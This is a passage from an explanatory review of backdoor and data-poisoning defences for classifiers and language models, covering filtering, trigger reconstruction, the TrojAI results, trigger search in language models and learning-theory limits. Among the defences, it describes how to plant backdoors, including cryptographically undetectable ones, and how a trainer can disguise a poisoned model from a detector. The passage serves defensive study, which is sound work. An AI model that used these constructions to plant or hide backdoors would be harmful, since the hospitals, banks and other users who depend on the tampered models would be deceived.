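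The study used one dataset, one network architecture and one share of false labels, and it had only one working trigger. A second trigger, a small patch in one corner of the image, succeeded 32.4% of the time, while FLIP's designers had reported 99.9%. The difference may be because FLIP's designers put patches in all four corners. Dey and Islam drew no conclusions about filtering from the second trigger.

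They consider the most important limit to be that DINOv2 was trained on web photographs much like those in CIFAR-10. A simple vote among nearest neighbours in its feature space classifies 96.3% of CIFAR-10 correctly. DINOv2 may not group chest X-rays by diagnosis nearly so well, and a filter that relies on neighbours would then have little basis for identifying suspect examples.

### What happens on larger datasets

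Abad and colleagues tested defences much more widely, though in less depth. For their 2025 survey, they reviewed 183 papers that proposed backdoor defences, then ran about 15 of the defences themselves, using the default settings in the published code. Their 2,798 completed runs covered five attacks, four network designs and three image collections, and took more than 170 days of computing time. Some of the defences delete examples, others change how the model learns, and others repair a finished model.

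The collections included CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and ImageNet-1K, the standard version of ImageNet with 1,000. Average results for four defences, in per cent, were:

| Defence | CIFAR-100 accuracy, clean data | ImageNet accuracy, clean data | ImageNet accuracy, 5% poisoned | ImageNet attack success, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | 69.4 | 70.9 | 74.1 |
| Meta-Sift | 12.6 | 70.9 | 71.1 | 0.5 |
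| Spectral signatures | 69.1 | 0.1 | 15.5 | 97.7 |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 79.9 | 69.7 | 0.1 | 33.3 |
| Neural attention distillation | 68.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50.0 |

(The top row averages the survey's figures for individual networks, and its last two entries cover all poisoning rates. Neural attention distillation retrains a finished model with help from clean examples.)

Only Meta-Sift, which selects a probably clean subset of the data, remained effective on ImageNet. Average attack success stayed at or below 1.4% at every poisoning rate, with no visible loss of accuracy. But on CIFAR-100 it reduced accuracy on clean data from about 80% to 12.6%, and attacks still succeeded 68.3% of the time when 20% of the data were poisoned. Accuracy may have fallen because a subset small enough to be almost certainly clean has too few examples of each of the 100 classes. That wouldn't explain why the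 method did so well with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the ImageNet result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Guessing among 1,000 classes gives an accuracy of 0.1%, so attack success means little for a model that scores this low. Deleting some suspect images shouldn't by itself reduce a classifier to guessing, so these failures probably have more to do with default settings than with the idea behind each defence. Abad and colleagues concede that using the defaults probably made several defences look worse than they are. But a developer who ran the same code unchanged would have the same problem.

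Two of the five attacks rarely worked on ImageNet even without a defence. One was Narcissus, the only clean-label attack in the survey's experiments, so Meta-Sift's success on ImageNet is evidence only about attacks that use false labels.

Abad and colleagues also repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times for each defence. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them. A low attack success rate in a single retrained model may therefore be due to chance.

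The survey suggests that published tests are often easier than real use. About 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, which contradicts the claim in the survey's introduction that tests against such attackers almost never happen. Most papers didn't discuss how the defence affects a model when there is no attack, although such discussion has become more common in recent years.

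### Relabelling and down-weighting

A developer can also keep a suspect example and change its label or its influence. Training normally minimises the sum of the losses on all examples, and each loss can have a weight:

total loss = Σ w_i · loss(x_i, y_i)

A weight of 1 keeps an example as it is, and a weight of 0 deletes it. Down-weighting assigns a weight between 0 and 1, and relabelling changes y_i.

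Relabelling suits label flipping, since putting the correct label back restores the original example. The difficulty is knowing the correct label. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) combines a prediction of the correct label with an estimate of how labels go wrong. In simplified form:

P(true label | text, recorded label) ∝ P(true label | text) · P(recorded label | true label)

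Suppose a news article has the label "sport", and a model gives business a probability of 0.55, science 0.40 and sport 0.05. Suppose also that labellers mark 5% of business articles, 15% of science articles and 80% of sport articles as sport. Multiplying each probability by the matching rate gives 0.0275 for business, 0.06 for science and 0.04 for sport, so the best replacement label is "science", even though the model alone would have picked "business". On a collection of news articles, relabelling this way raised a classifier's accuracy from 71.17% to 75.50%, while two other relabelling methods reached 73.07% and 73.40%. But an attacker doesn't have to follow labellers' habits, so these rates could be badly wrong for a poisoned dataset.

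The model that proposes new labels may also have learned from the false ones. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) found that some replacement labels repeated the wrong label, even for images the method had rated as likely clean. Dey and Islam found the same problem in the poisoned model's feature space, and a model not trained on the suspect labels might help here too. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) assumes in its tests that somebody relabels every detected error correctly, but notes that real relabelling can miss errors or introduce new ones.

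Relabelling can help against a backdoor when the attack relies on false labels. For example, if an image of a truck with a trigger is labelled "deer", correcting the label to "truck" should teach the model to ignore the trigger. In a clean-label attack, the labels are already correct, so relabelling has nothing to change.

There is also a theoretical case against always deleting suspect examples. *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (2025) proves, using an influence estimate, that relabelling an example and suitably reducing its weight can give lower error on clean data than deleting it. Deletion is the special case in which the weight is zero, so the best weight can't be worse than deletion. In practice, someone has to choose the weight without knowing which examples are poisoned. Even a low weight may be too high. Five hundred triggered images with a weight of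 0.1 contribute as much to the total loss as 50 ordinary ones, and a network that trains for long enough may fit them anyway.

Whether any of these changes improves accuracy depends largely on how many labels are wrong. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports 22 tests on image collections with many labelling errors. Deleting the flagged examples and retraining raised accuracy in every test, by 11.6 points on average. The largest gains, of 28 to 47 points, came where 60% of the labels were wrong. Deleting the same number of examples at random changed accuracy by less than 2 points in either direction, so the gains depended on which examples were deleted.

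*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) found that deleting suspect examples did not improve a classifier that predicts which apps Google will remove from its store. Three detectors agreed on 7,598 suspect labels among 870,514 apps. Deleting those apps lowered the classifier's AUROC by 0.0003, and reversing their labels didn't help either. Deleting every app that any detector had flagged lowered it by 0.0228. The 7,598 labels were under 1% of the total, so even perfect corrections could hardly have changed an overall score. A backdoor can also involve a small share of the data, so a developer shouldn't expect successful filtering to improve accuracy.

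### Changing how the model learns

Robust training aims to stop a model from learning the backdoor while the poisoned examples remain in the dataset. *NT-ML* (2025) first trains a model normally, then uses that model's outputs in place of the recorded labels to train a second one that is less vulnerable to the poison. The two models then learn from each other. The paper reports that this method defends against six attacks, including Narcissus and two other clean-label attacks.

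The survey by Abad and colleagues allows a direct comparison between deletion and robust training on CIFAR-100. The deletion method is spectral signatures. The robust training method is PDB, in which the defender plants their own backdoor to override the attacker's. With 5% of the data poisoned, attacks succeeded on average 22.0% of the time against PDB and 79.6% against spectral signatures. Accuracy was 62.2% with PDB and 55.0% with spectral signatures, although the two defences had reduced accuracy by about the same amount on clean data. On ImageNet, PDB didn't finish within the ten-hour limit.

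Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, combine robust training with deletion. Their method, HARVEY, deliberately trains a model to be as strongly backdoored as possible and uses it to find the poison:

1. Train a model on all the data, and treat the half that it fits best as suspect, because models usually learn a trigger quickly.
2. Train a new model to fit the suspect half and to get the other half wrong. Use it to divide the data again, and repeat for several rounds.
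3. Go back to the model from the first round to rescue honest examples from the suspect group.
4. Delete the remaining suspects and train the final model on everything else.

In the second step, an example is suspect if the backdoored model gives its recorded label a probability above one half. After many rounds, the model gives the target label so readily that most clean pictures of the target class also exceed this threshold. If the attacker's label is "deer", the filter would delete most of the real deer, and the final model would be bad at recognising them. The model from the first round still retains some information about ordinary deer, so it can separate them from the poisoned images.

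Zhao and Wressnegger report attack success below 2% in the worst case, with little loss of clean accuracy. Most of their attacks poisoned 10% of the data, which makes a trigger easy to learn and gives the first step many poisoned examples to start from. An attack with far fewer poisoned examples would be a harder test.

Dey and Islam tested only deletion. Because deletion saturated in their experiments, they suggest trying relabelling, down-weighting and robust training against the same attack.

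### When the data were clean all along

If most datasets have not been poisoned, most filtering only removes legitimate examples. The harm can be very small. On correctly labelled data, the method in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* deleted at most 1.2% of the examples and changed accuracy by at most 0.13 points.

Other filters delete many examples whether or not the data are poisoned. SPECTRE with a 20% cut would remove 10,000 images from an untouched CIFAR-10. The nearest-neighbour rule would probably remove about 1,600, judging by the number of clean images it flagged in Dey and Islam's poisoned versions. In the survey by Abad and colleagues, spectral signatures lowered average accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 data by about 11 points. This figure is approximate because some runs failed and the averages may not cover exactly the same networks.

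Removing suspect examples can greatly reduce accuracy on a rare group while barely changing the average. Suppose photographs of an unusual dog breed make up 0.1% of a dataset, and a filter deletes nearly all of them because their neighbours are photographs of other breeds. If accuracy on that breed falls from 80% to 20%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.06 points. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) warns that filtering might remove a minority class or group from a dataset altogether.

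*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) shows the effect in a controlled experiment. Its filter removes examples that a model would memorise, which is meant to protect privacy but raises the same problem as removing suspected poison. The researchers coloured handwritten digits so that most even digits were red and most odd ones blue, with a minority of each in the other colour. The filter removed minority digits more often, and the model became worse at classifying them. The effect was stronger when the minority was smaller. A model has to memorise more about examples that few others resemble, and many poison detectors treat such isolated examples as suspicious.

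Filters for real text collections also delete more examples from some classes than from others. In one test in *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026), 1,160 of the 1,234 deleted examples came from a single class. In another, confident learning deleted 3.75% of a set of texts labelled by emotion, and more than half of the deleted texts were labelled "sarcasm" or "neutral", which people often find hard to tell apart. The classifier's macro-F1 then fell from 0.9353 to 0.9320.

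To check for such losses, a developer needs to know which group each deleted example belonged to, and that information can be unreliable too. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026) describes a construction-robotics project in which a quality filter selectively rejected records of people in rare poses. The pose labels of the rejected records contained so many errors that the researchers couldn't establish this with a simple count and had to confirm it with other measurements.

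A developer with a trusted test set can measure how much accuracy is lost to filtering by training one model on all the data and another on the filtered data, then comparing their accuracy on each class. It is harder to measure how much filtering protects against a backdoor, because the developer doesn't know the attacker's trigger. The developer can plant a known backdoor in a copy of the dataset, filter the copy, retrain the model on it and measure how often the attack succeeds. This shows how well the filter works against that backdoor, but a real attacker may have used a different one.

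## Looking for signs of tampering in the trained model

Only someone with the training data can filter it and retrain. A hospital that downloads an X-ray classifier has just the model, but it can inspect the parameters and run the model on any inputs it chooses. With that access, it can search for a trigger or compare the model with others whose history is known.

### Reconstructing a trigger

Most methods of trigger reconstruction build on Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019. To make a clean classifier label a truck "deer", someone usually has to change much of the picture. In a backdoored classifier, a few pixels in the right pattern are enough. The defender needs some clean pictures, but not the training set, and follows these steps:

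1. Pick a class t and suppose that it is the attacker's target.
2. Search for a mask m, which sets how strongly to overwrite each pixel, and a pattern Δ to overwrite the pixels with. Together they should send pictures of other classes to t while changing as little as possible:

   minimise over m and Δ: Σ loss(f((1 − m) · x + m · Δ), t) + λ · (sum of the mask)

3. Repeat the search for every class.
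4. Flag the model if one class needs a much smaller mask than the others.

Here f is the model, the first sum runs over the clean pictures x, and λ sets how much weight goes to keeping the mask small. Suppose the masks for ten classes add up to 95, 102, 98, 110, 90, 105, 100, 12, 97 and 103 pixels. The median is 99, and the median distance from it is 4. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives 5.9. A mask is suspicious if it is below the median by more than twice this value. The 12-pixel mask is 87 pixels below, or about 15 times the value, while the 90-pixel mask is 9 pixels below, or about 1.5 times.

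The last step fails if an attacker plants a backdoor in every class, because no class then stands out. The search for a small mask fails if the trigger is large, such as a pasted hat. If the trigger works only on pictures of one class, the defender has to search every ordered pair of classes, which means 90 searches for ten classes and 9,900 for a hundred.

An investigator can look at a reconstructed trigger but may find it hard to recognise. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe a competition entry that used an image generator to make reconstructed triggers clearer. The organisers asked 100 people to identify each trigger from eight options. Of these, 92% recognised a clownfish patch and 82% a smiley face. Between 5% and 27% recognised each of four triggers that restyled the whole picture, for example to look like elephant skin, while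 guessing would give 12.5%.

### Classifiers trained to recognise backdoored models

A defender can also train a classifier to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. The defender collects many models of both kinds, turns each into a list of numbers, and trains the classifier on the lists. The numbers can be statistics of the parameters, such as their average, extremes and distribution, or they can describe the model's behaviour. Universal Litmus Patterns (ULP), for example, feeds a few artificial images to every model and classifies each model by its outputs.

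A simple check for a backdoor is to add up each class's weights in the network's last layer and look for an unusually large total. In many networks, this layer scores each class by a weighted sum of features that are never negative. A backdoor's target class must score highest on its own pictures and also on any picture with the trigger, so its weights tend to be larger than those of other classes. The totals vary more in some kinds of network than in others, so choosing a good cut-off still requires other models for comparison.

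Checking a new model this way takes very little time, but building the detector takes a lot of computation. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, note that ULP and a similar method each need more than 1,000 models. The detector gives only a probability, with no trigger to inspect, and it may be wrong for kinds of backdoor missing from the collection.

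### Results of the TrojAI programme

The largest test of these methods was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. In each round, teams developed detectors on a supplied set of clean and backdoored models, and the organisers then ran the detectors on models the teams had not seen. The early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones added text classifiers, malware detectors and large language models.

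Reese and colleagues judge that trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. Detectors were scored by AUROC, which here measures how well they rank whole models rather than training examples. In the first four image rounds, a team led by Purdue University used trigger reconstruction and scored between 0.90 and 0.92. A team from Indiana University, also using it, scored between 0.61 and 0.71 in three of those rounds. Two teams reached 1.00 on language models in April 2024.

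These scores probably make the methods look better than they are. They come from 17 rounds, and according to the report, the methods worked acceptably in only "more than half" of all rounds. The language models in the April 2024 round had fixed trigger phrases and fixed responses, and the programme did not test models with more than about seven billion parameters. The report still calls today's large language models an unsolved security problem.

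Detectors based on parameters were fast and did best on small models, but got worse as models grew. Many detectors were also sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which suggests that teams had tuned them to particular rounds. NIST, which published the results, warns that a detector's score applies only to the dataset used.

The evaluators also tried detectors on models with weaker backdoors, which can still be useful to an attacker who gets many attempts. In a question-answering round, the typical detector's AUROC fell by less than 0.05. In the language-model round, they took four detectors with perfect scores and tested them on models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. That test used only 12 models, so the exact scores mean little, but a perfect score clearly did not guarantee good results on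 slightly different backdoors.

### Comparing a model with trusted ones

A customer who knows how a model was supposed to be trained can train clean versions and look for differences. One clean version isn't enough, because honest training runs also differ. Berta and colleagues imagine a consumer protection authority that poses as an ordinary customer and orders a model from a training company. The authority supplies the data and the training recipe, and wants to know whether the company added anything.

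One way to tamper with training data is to add pictures unrelated to the task, such as fruit labelled "horse". This creates a semantic backdoor: the model labels fruit "horse" while still recognising real horses. The fruit itself is the trigger, so there is no small pattern to reconstruct.

The authority first trains 14 clean and 14 poisoned models of its own. To compare two models on one picture, it takes the lists of class scores z₁ and z₂ that they produce and calculates

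distance = 1 − (z₁ · z₂) / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖)

The distance between the models is the standard deviation of this figure over many pictures. A model's suspicion score is its median distance from the clean models. The authority chooses the cut-off that gives the highest J, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. Guessing gives a J of 0 and perfect detection gives 1.

Berta and colleagues tested each of the 28 models using the other 27 to set the cut-off. They also repeated the test with adversarial training, in which the trainer slightly alters each picture to mislead the model and teaches it to answer correctly anyway. Imagenette is a ten-class part of ImageNet. The values of J were:

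| Method | CIFAR-10, normal training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Imagenette, normal training | Imagenette, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from clean models | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| SCALE-UP (best version) | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| K-Arm | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

SCALE-UP multiplies an image's pixel values and checks whether the prediction stays the same. K-Arm's failure is unsurprising because it searches for small triggers, which these models don't have. A J of 0.86 means 26 correct verdicts out of 28, and with so few models, even a perfect result is compatible with a true J of about 0.8. The researchers also chose their distance measure after trying many combinations on the same models. The same settings gave a J of only 0.50 on a collection of faces.

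A company that knows the test can train its poisoned model to copy a clean model's scores on ordinary pictures. The authority can then generate pictures that the suspect model confidently assigns to a class but represents differently from normal members of that class. For a model poisoned with fruit labelled "horse", the generated "horses" looked like fruit. Across 50 models, some of them disguised in this way, J was 0.72 with generated pictures and 0.48 with ordinary ones. Two other detection methods, ULP and K-Arm, scored 0.28 and 0.

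The whole procedure takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model, although the authority can reuse its cut-off as long as the task stays secret. A company could also fail the test by training for less time than agreed. Passing shows only how the company treated that order, and a company that suspected a test could behave honestly until it was over.

### A hidden class without a trigger

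Few customers could afford to train a pool of models. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) studies similar tampering when the defender has only the finished model and 30 clean pictures of each class. In a latent-class attack, the attacker adds training pictures of something outside the classifier's intended classes and labels them as one of those classes. An access-control system might then learn to accept an intruder.

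In each CIFAR-10 test, the researchers removed one class from the list of possible answers and relabelled all its training pictures as one of the remaining nine. They tested all 90 possible pairs of hidden and target classes. On average, the models assigned 93.4% of new pictures of the hidden class to the target class. Their clean accuracy was 93.0%, compared with 93.5% for clean models.

The detector searches for a picture z that the model classifies confidently even though its features resemble those of no known class:

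minimise over z: average over known classes k of max(0, cos(h(z), μ_k)) + β · H(z)

h(z) is the list of features for z, μ_k is the average of the features that are characteristic of class k, and cos measures how similar the two are. H(z) is the model's uncertainty, and β is its weight. The defender runs the search from 64 random starting points and keeps the confident result that least resembles the known classes. If the resemblance is below a cut-off, the model is suspect, because such pictures should be hard to find for a clean model.

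The detector's AUROC was 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on ten classes from Tiny ImageNet, compared with 0.60 and 0.36 for Neural Cleanse. A method got credit for a detection only if it also named the right target class, so the 0.36 doesn't mean that Neural Cleanse did worse than guessing. Each collection had only 10 clean models, so the false-alarm rates are rough. The attack doubled the size of the target class on CIFAR-10, and the researchers did not test a smaller attack or an attacker who knew about the detector.

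### Searching a language model for its trigger

Text triggers are harder to reconstruct than image triggers because a defender can't change a word by a tiny amount and measure the effect, as they can with a pixel. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in about 800 language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assume the defender has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data or clean copy of the model.

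The simplest method was the most successful. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens (words or pieces of words), inserted each into about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had added the trigger to the list, and they inserted every candidate in the position where the trigger had appeared in training. A real defender could try every token in the vocabulary but not every phrase, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token phrases.

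Three methods that use the model's gradients to build a trigger step by step never recovered the planted one. They instead found jailbreaks, strings that get a model to ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. Jailbreaks also made the ranking unreliable. In one model trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens produced the attacker's answer, so the trigger's first-place rank was not meaningful.

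To separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how much each candidate weakened the link between the prompt and the parameters behind the model's normal behaviour. Triggers usually weakened it more than jailbreaks did. Keeping only candidates that cut the link's measured strength to 0.80 of its usual value or less removed most of the jailbreaks and few of the triggers. But the method's description gives a cut-off of 0.70, so the filter needs testing on new models with the cut-off fixed in advance.

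Some backdoored models also scored up to 10 points higher or lower than clean ones on TruthfulQA, but a defender would have trouble using this clue without a clean copy for comparison. More helpfully, triggers based on meaning can spread to related phrases. A model trained to respond to phrases referring to Joe Biden also responded to ones referring to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time, so a defender might discover such a backdoor without guessing the exact phrase.

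### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these detectors can miss backdoors that a better detector might find. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some backdoors no practical detector exists, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications, and the company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse any decision by slightly changing the application.

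Their first construction uses digital signatures. The company adds a step to the model that checks whether the least significant digits of an application form a valid signature on the rest, and reverses the decision if they do. Ordinary applications practically never contain a valid signature. A bank that can only submit applications and see the decisions cannot find one on which the original and altered models differ, unless it can forge signatures. The construction works for any classifier, but its guarantee doesn't cover a bank that reads the model's code, because the extra step might be visible there.

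The second construction hides the backdoor even from a bank that has the parameters, the training data and the random numbers used in training. It applies to a simple kind of classifier based on random Fourier features:

φ_i(x) = cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i))

h(x) = sign(Σ w_i φ_i(x))

An honest trainer draws each g_i at random from a bell curve and then learns the weights w_i from the data. The dishonest trainer picks a small secret change s and draws values of g_i that look random, but for which g_i · s is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign:

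φ_i(x + s) ≈ −φ_i(x), so h(x + s) = −h(x)

The second equation can fail when the weighted sum is very close to zero. To detect the backdoor, the bank would have to notice the hidden pattern in the g_i, which is a version of a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. No efficient algorithm can solve this problem if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. Some signature methods designed to withstand quantum computers rely on similar assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for networks with one hidden layer, based on a different assumption.

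Without the key, an observer with a realistic amount of computing power cannot tell whether the trainer used genuine or rigged random numbers, though one with unlimited computing power could find the pattern. The limit that Pichler and colleagues proved comes instead from not knowing the attacker's distribution. The 2022 proof does not cover deep networks that are trained in the usual way and whose parameters are fully accessible. In 2024 Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended the attack to a much wider range of networks, but only if the trainer delivers them in a cryptographically scrambled form.

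The theorem is about dishonest trainers. In the second construction, the company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, and every training example can be genuine, so records of the data's origin offer no protection. An outsider who supplies poisoned examples can't choose the g_i or add a signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoned data would probably leave traces that methods such as spectral signatures could find. This is a conjecture, and those methods miss many known attacks, but the theorem doesn't imply that a hospital training its own model should give up on detection.

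### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest several ways to protect a customer who can't detect a backdoor. The customer could supply the random numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer used them. This works best when the trainer provides only computing power and doesn't choose the method. The customer could also train the delivered model a little further, but they show how to build signature backdoors that survive this.

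The customer can also run the model on several copies of each input, each with random noise added, and combine the answers. This can mask the attacker's change if the customer knows how large that change might be. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan a larger change, and enough noise to mask that might make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

In 2024 Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan proved that a customer can remove even undetectable backdoors for some tasks. The simplest version of the idea applies when the correct answers follow a linear rule, so that the answer for a + b is the answer for a plus the answer for b. Instead of asking the suspect model M about x directly, the customer picks a random r and calculates

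corrected answer = M(x + r) − M(r)

The attacker may have prepared x, but x + r and r each look like a random input. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, the chance that at least one of the two answers is wrong is at most 2%, and repeating the calculation with other values of r reduces the risk further. The proofs require the correct answers to have this kind of structure. Nobody knows of a comparable rule for recognising deer or pneumonia.

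In its final year, TrojAI also began work on repairing backdoored models. One team trained a network on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, to correct a suspect model's internal signals as it runs. The method scored at least 0.94 on a measure that combines lower attack success with preserved accuracy, while deleting some of the model's weights scored 0.52. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal unsolved, because a defender can't be certain that no trace of the backdoor remains.

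### Tracing a suspicious response to its cause

Suppose a detector finds a 12-pixel pattern that makes an X-ray classifier label almost any scan "healthy". The hospital knows that the model has a dangerous response, but not how it got there. Someone may have poisoned the data, altered the training code, or edited the parameters after training. Reese and colleagues also describe backdoors built into a network's architecture, for instance through a modified activation function, which turns a layer's sums into its outputs.

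The pattern may also be a shortcut that the model learned from untampered data, like the tennis ball that fools ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The TrojAI teams found that many clean models had such weaknesses, which often caused false alarms.

If the hospital can get the training data, it can train several new models with its own code and random numbers. If none of them responds to the pattern, the data alone probably didn't cause the response, and the more likely source is the trainer or someone who handled the finished model. If the response reappears, the data is the likely cause, and the hospital can trace the examples responsible to their source. A hospital that has only the model can't run this test, but it can reject the model without knowing the cause.

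## How much tampering it takes to harm a classifier

The amount of tampering it takes to harm a classifier depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants to raise the error rate across all inputs needs to tamper with a sizeable share of the training data. But a fixed number of poisoned examples can be enough to control the classifier's answers on a few chosen inputs, however large the rest of the dataset is. For example, a hospital that traces a backdoor to its training data may find only a few hundred poisoned scans among many thousands of clean ones.

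### Overall error

The classic limit on overall error comes from Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, which uses a model of attack that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1985. Each training example is honest with probability 1 − β. With probability β, it comes instead from an attacker who knows the correct rule and the state of the learning algorithm, and who can supply anything. Kearns and Li prove that a learner can reliably keep its error below e only if

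β < e / (1 + e)

If a fraction β of the training data is corrupt, no learning algorithm can guarantee an error below β/(1 − β), however much computing power it has. When 5% of the data is corrupt, this minimum error is about 5.3%. To guarantee 90% accuracy, the corrupted fraction has to be below about 9.1%.

The proof constructs two possible rules for classifying mail correctly, and the attacker makes them indistinguishable. In a simplified version, suppose that 5.26% of honest mail consists of identical copies of one newsletter. Rule A classes the newsletter as legitimate and rule B classes it as spam, but they agree about all other mail. A filter learns from 10,000 messages, 500 of them from the attacker. About 500 of the 9,500 honest messages are copies of the newsletter.

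- If A is correct, the honest copies have the label "legitimate", and the attacker adds 500 copies labelled "spam".
- If B is correct, the honest copies have the label "spam", and the attacker adds 500 copies labelled "legitimate".

Either way, the filter receives 9,000 other messages and 1,000 newsletters, 500 of them labeled each way. This data gives no basis for choosing between A and B, and the wrong choice misclassifies 5.26% of honest mail. Collecting ten times as much data wouldn't help if the attacker still supplied 5% of it.

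More data does help when the corruption rate is below the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that the number of examples a learner needs is at least of the order of

e/Δ² + d/Δ

Here Δ is the gap between the limit and the actual corruption rate. The VC dimension d measures how flexible a class of rules is. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Close to the limit, where the first term dominates, halving Δ quadruples the number of examples needed.

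Random errors do much less harm than deliberate tampering. If labellers have a 20% chance of mislabelling each copy of a newsletter, about 80% of the copies still have the correct label, and a filter can follow the majority. Kearns and Li contrast their limit with work by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird, who showed that for some kinds of rule, learners can cope with random label errors at any rate below one half.

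A learner that uses examples of only one class tolerates far less tampering. For rules that require a particular combination of yes-or-no features, Kearns and Li prove that such a learner can tolerate corruption in less than e/(n − 1) of its examples, where e is the target error and n is the number of features. With 100 features and a target error of 10%, the limit is about 0.1%.

All these limits describe the best possible learner in the worst possible case, so a real classifier may do better or worse than them. Khan and Abusager's random forest did much better than the limits when its labels were flipped at random, and SpamBayes did much worse against the dictionary attack.

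### Attackers who choose which examples to replace

*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) introduced an attacker who sees the whole clean sample and then chooses which examples to replace. The attacker in Kearns and Li's model cannot choose which examples to corrupt. If the stronger attacker can replace a fraction η of the examples, the lowest error that a learner can guarantee rises to 2η, or 10% for 5% corruption.

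Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, outlines the proof, which the newsletter example can also illustrate. Suppose the newsletter now makes up 10% of mail, so that a clean sample of 10,000 messages contains 1,000 copies. The attacker reverses the labels on 500 of them. The filter again has equal numbers of each label to learn from, but the wrong choice now misclassifies 10% of mail. This attacker can do twice as much damage because each reversed label removes a correct example as well as adding a false one.

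Which model fits a real case depends on the attacker's access. A clinic that supplies 5% of a hospital's X-rays can send whatever it likes but cannot change the other 95%, so it is close to the attacker in the malicious model. An intruder who can edit the hospital's label file fits the nasty model.

Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, show that the size of this difference depends on whether the learner has to work for every possible distribution of inputs. If it does, the difference is modest, because an efficient method with error e against malicious corruption can be converted into one with error of about e(1 − η) + η against nasty corruption. Substituting the malicious limit for e gives exactly 2η. If the learner only has to work for one known distribution, the difference has no upper limit, assuming certain standard cryptographic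 tools exist. For some tasks, an efficient learner can cope with malicious corruption at a given rate, but a nasty attacker who changes a thousandth as many examples can keep every efficient learner close to guessing.

The limits of 5.3% and 10% also assume that the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. A filter that tosses a coin for each newsletter is wrong about half of them, whichever rule is correct. Blanc works out the lowest error that classifiers can guarantee when they may choose answers at random. With 5% corruption, the figures are:

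| What the attacker can do | Fixed answers | Random answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Supply 5% of the examples, without choosing which | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Choose 5% of the examples and replace them | 10% | 7.5% |
| Choose 5% of the examples and change their labels | 10% | 5% |

The 7.5% also falls to 5% if the learner knows how the inputs are distributed. A large enough set of trusted examples can supply this knowledge, and the examples are cheaper to collect because they don't need labels.

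Blanc shows that classifiers with fixed answers can match the right-hand column if no single input is common. Image collections rarely contain the same photograph twice, so the lower figures probably apply to image classifiers.

Every figure in the table gets smaller as the corrupted fraction does. An attacker who controls 250 of a million training examples could force the best possible learner to an error rate of at most 0.05%.

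### Room for a backdoor

Those 250 examples might still be enough for a backdoor, which barely lowers a filter's overall accuracy because ordinary mail hardly ever contains the trigger.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, explain what makes this possible. Consider a filter that classes a message as spam if its score is above zero:

score = a·x₁ + b·x₂ + c·x₃

The first two features describe ordinary wording, and x₃ is 1 if the message contains a certain odd phrase and 0 otherwise. Since x₃ is 0 in all clean mail, the clean examples don't constrain the weight c. An attacker adds spam messages that contain the phrase and labels them "legitimate". If ordinary spam never scores above 10, setting c to −20 fits every clean and poisoned training example. All spam with the phrase then gets through, and messages without it keep their old scores.

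Manoj and Blum call this spare room "memorization capacity". It is the largest number of separate groups of inputs, all absent from ordinary data, that a class of rules can label in any combination without changing its answers on ordinary inputs. A linear classifier with 1,000 features has a capacity of at least 900 if its data vary in only 100 dimensions, so an attacker could plant 900 backdoors in it at once.

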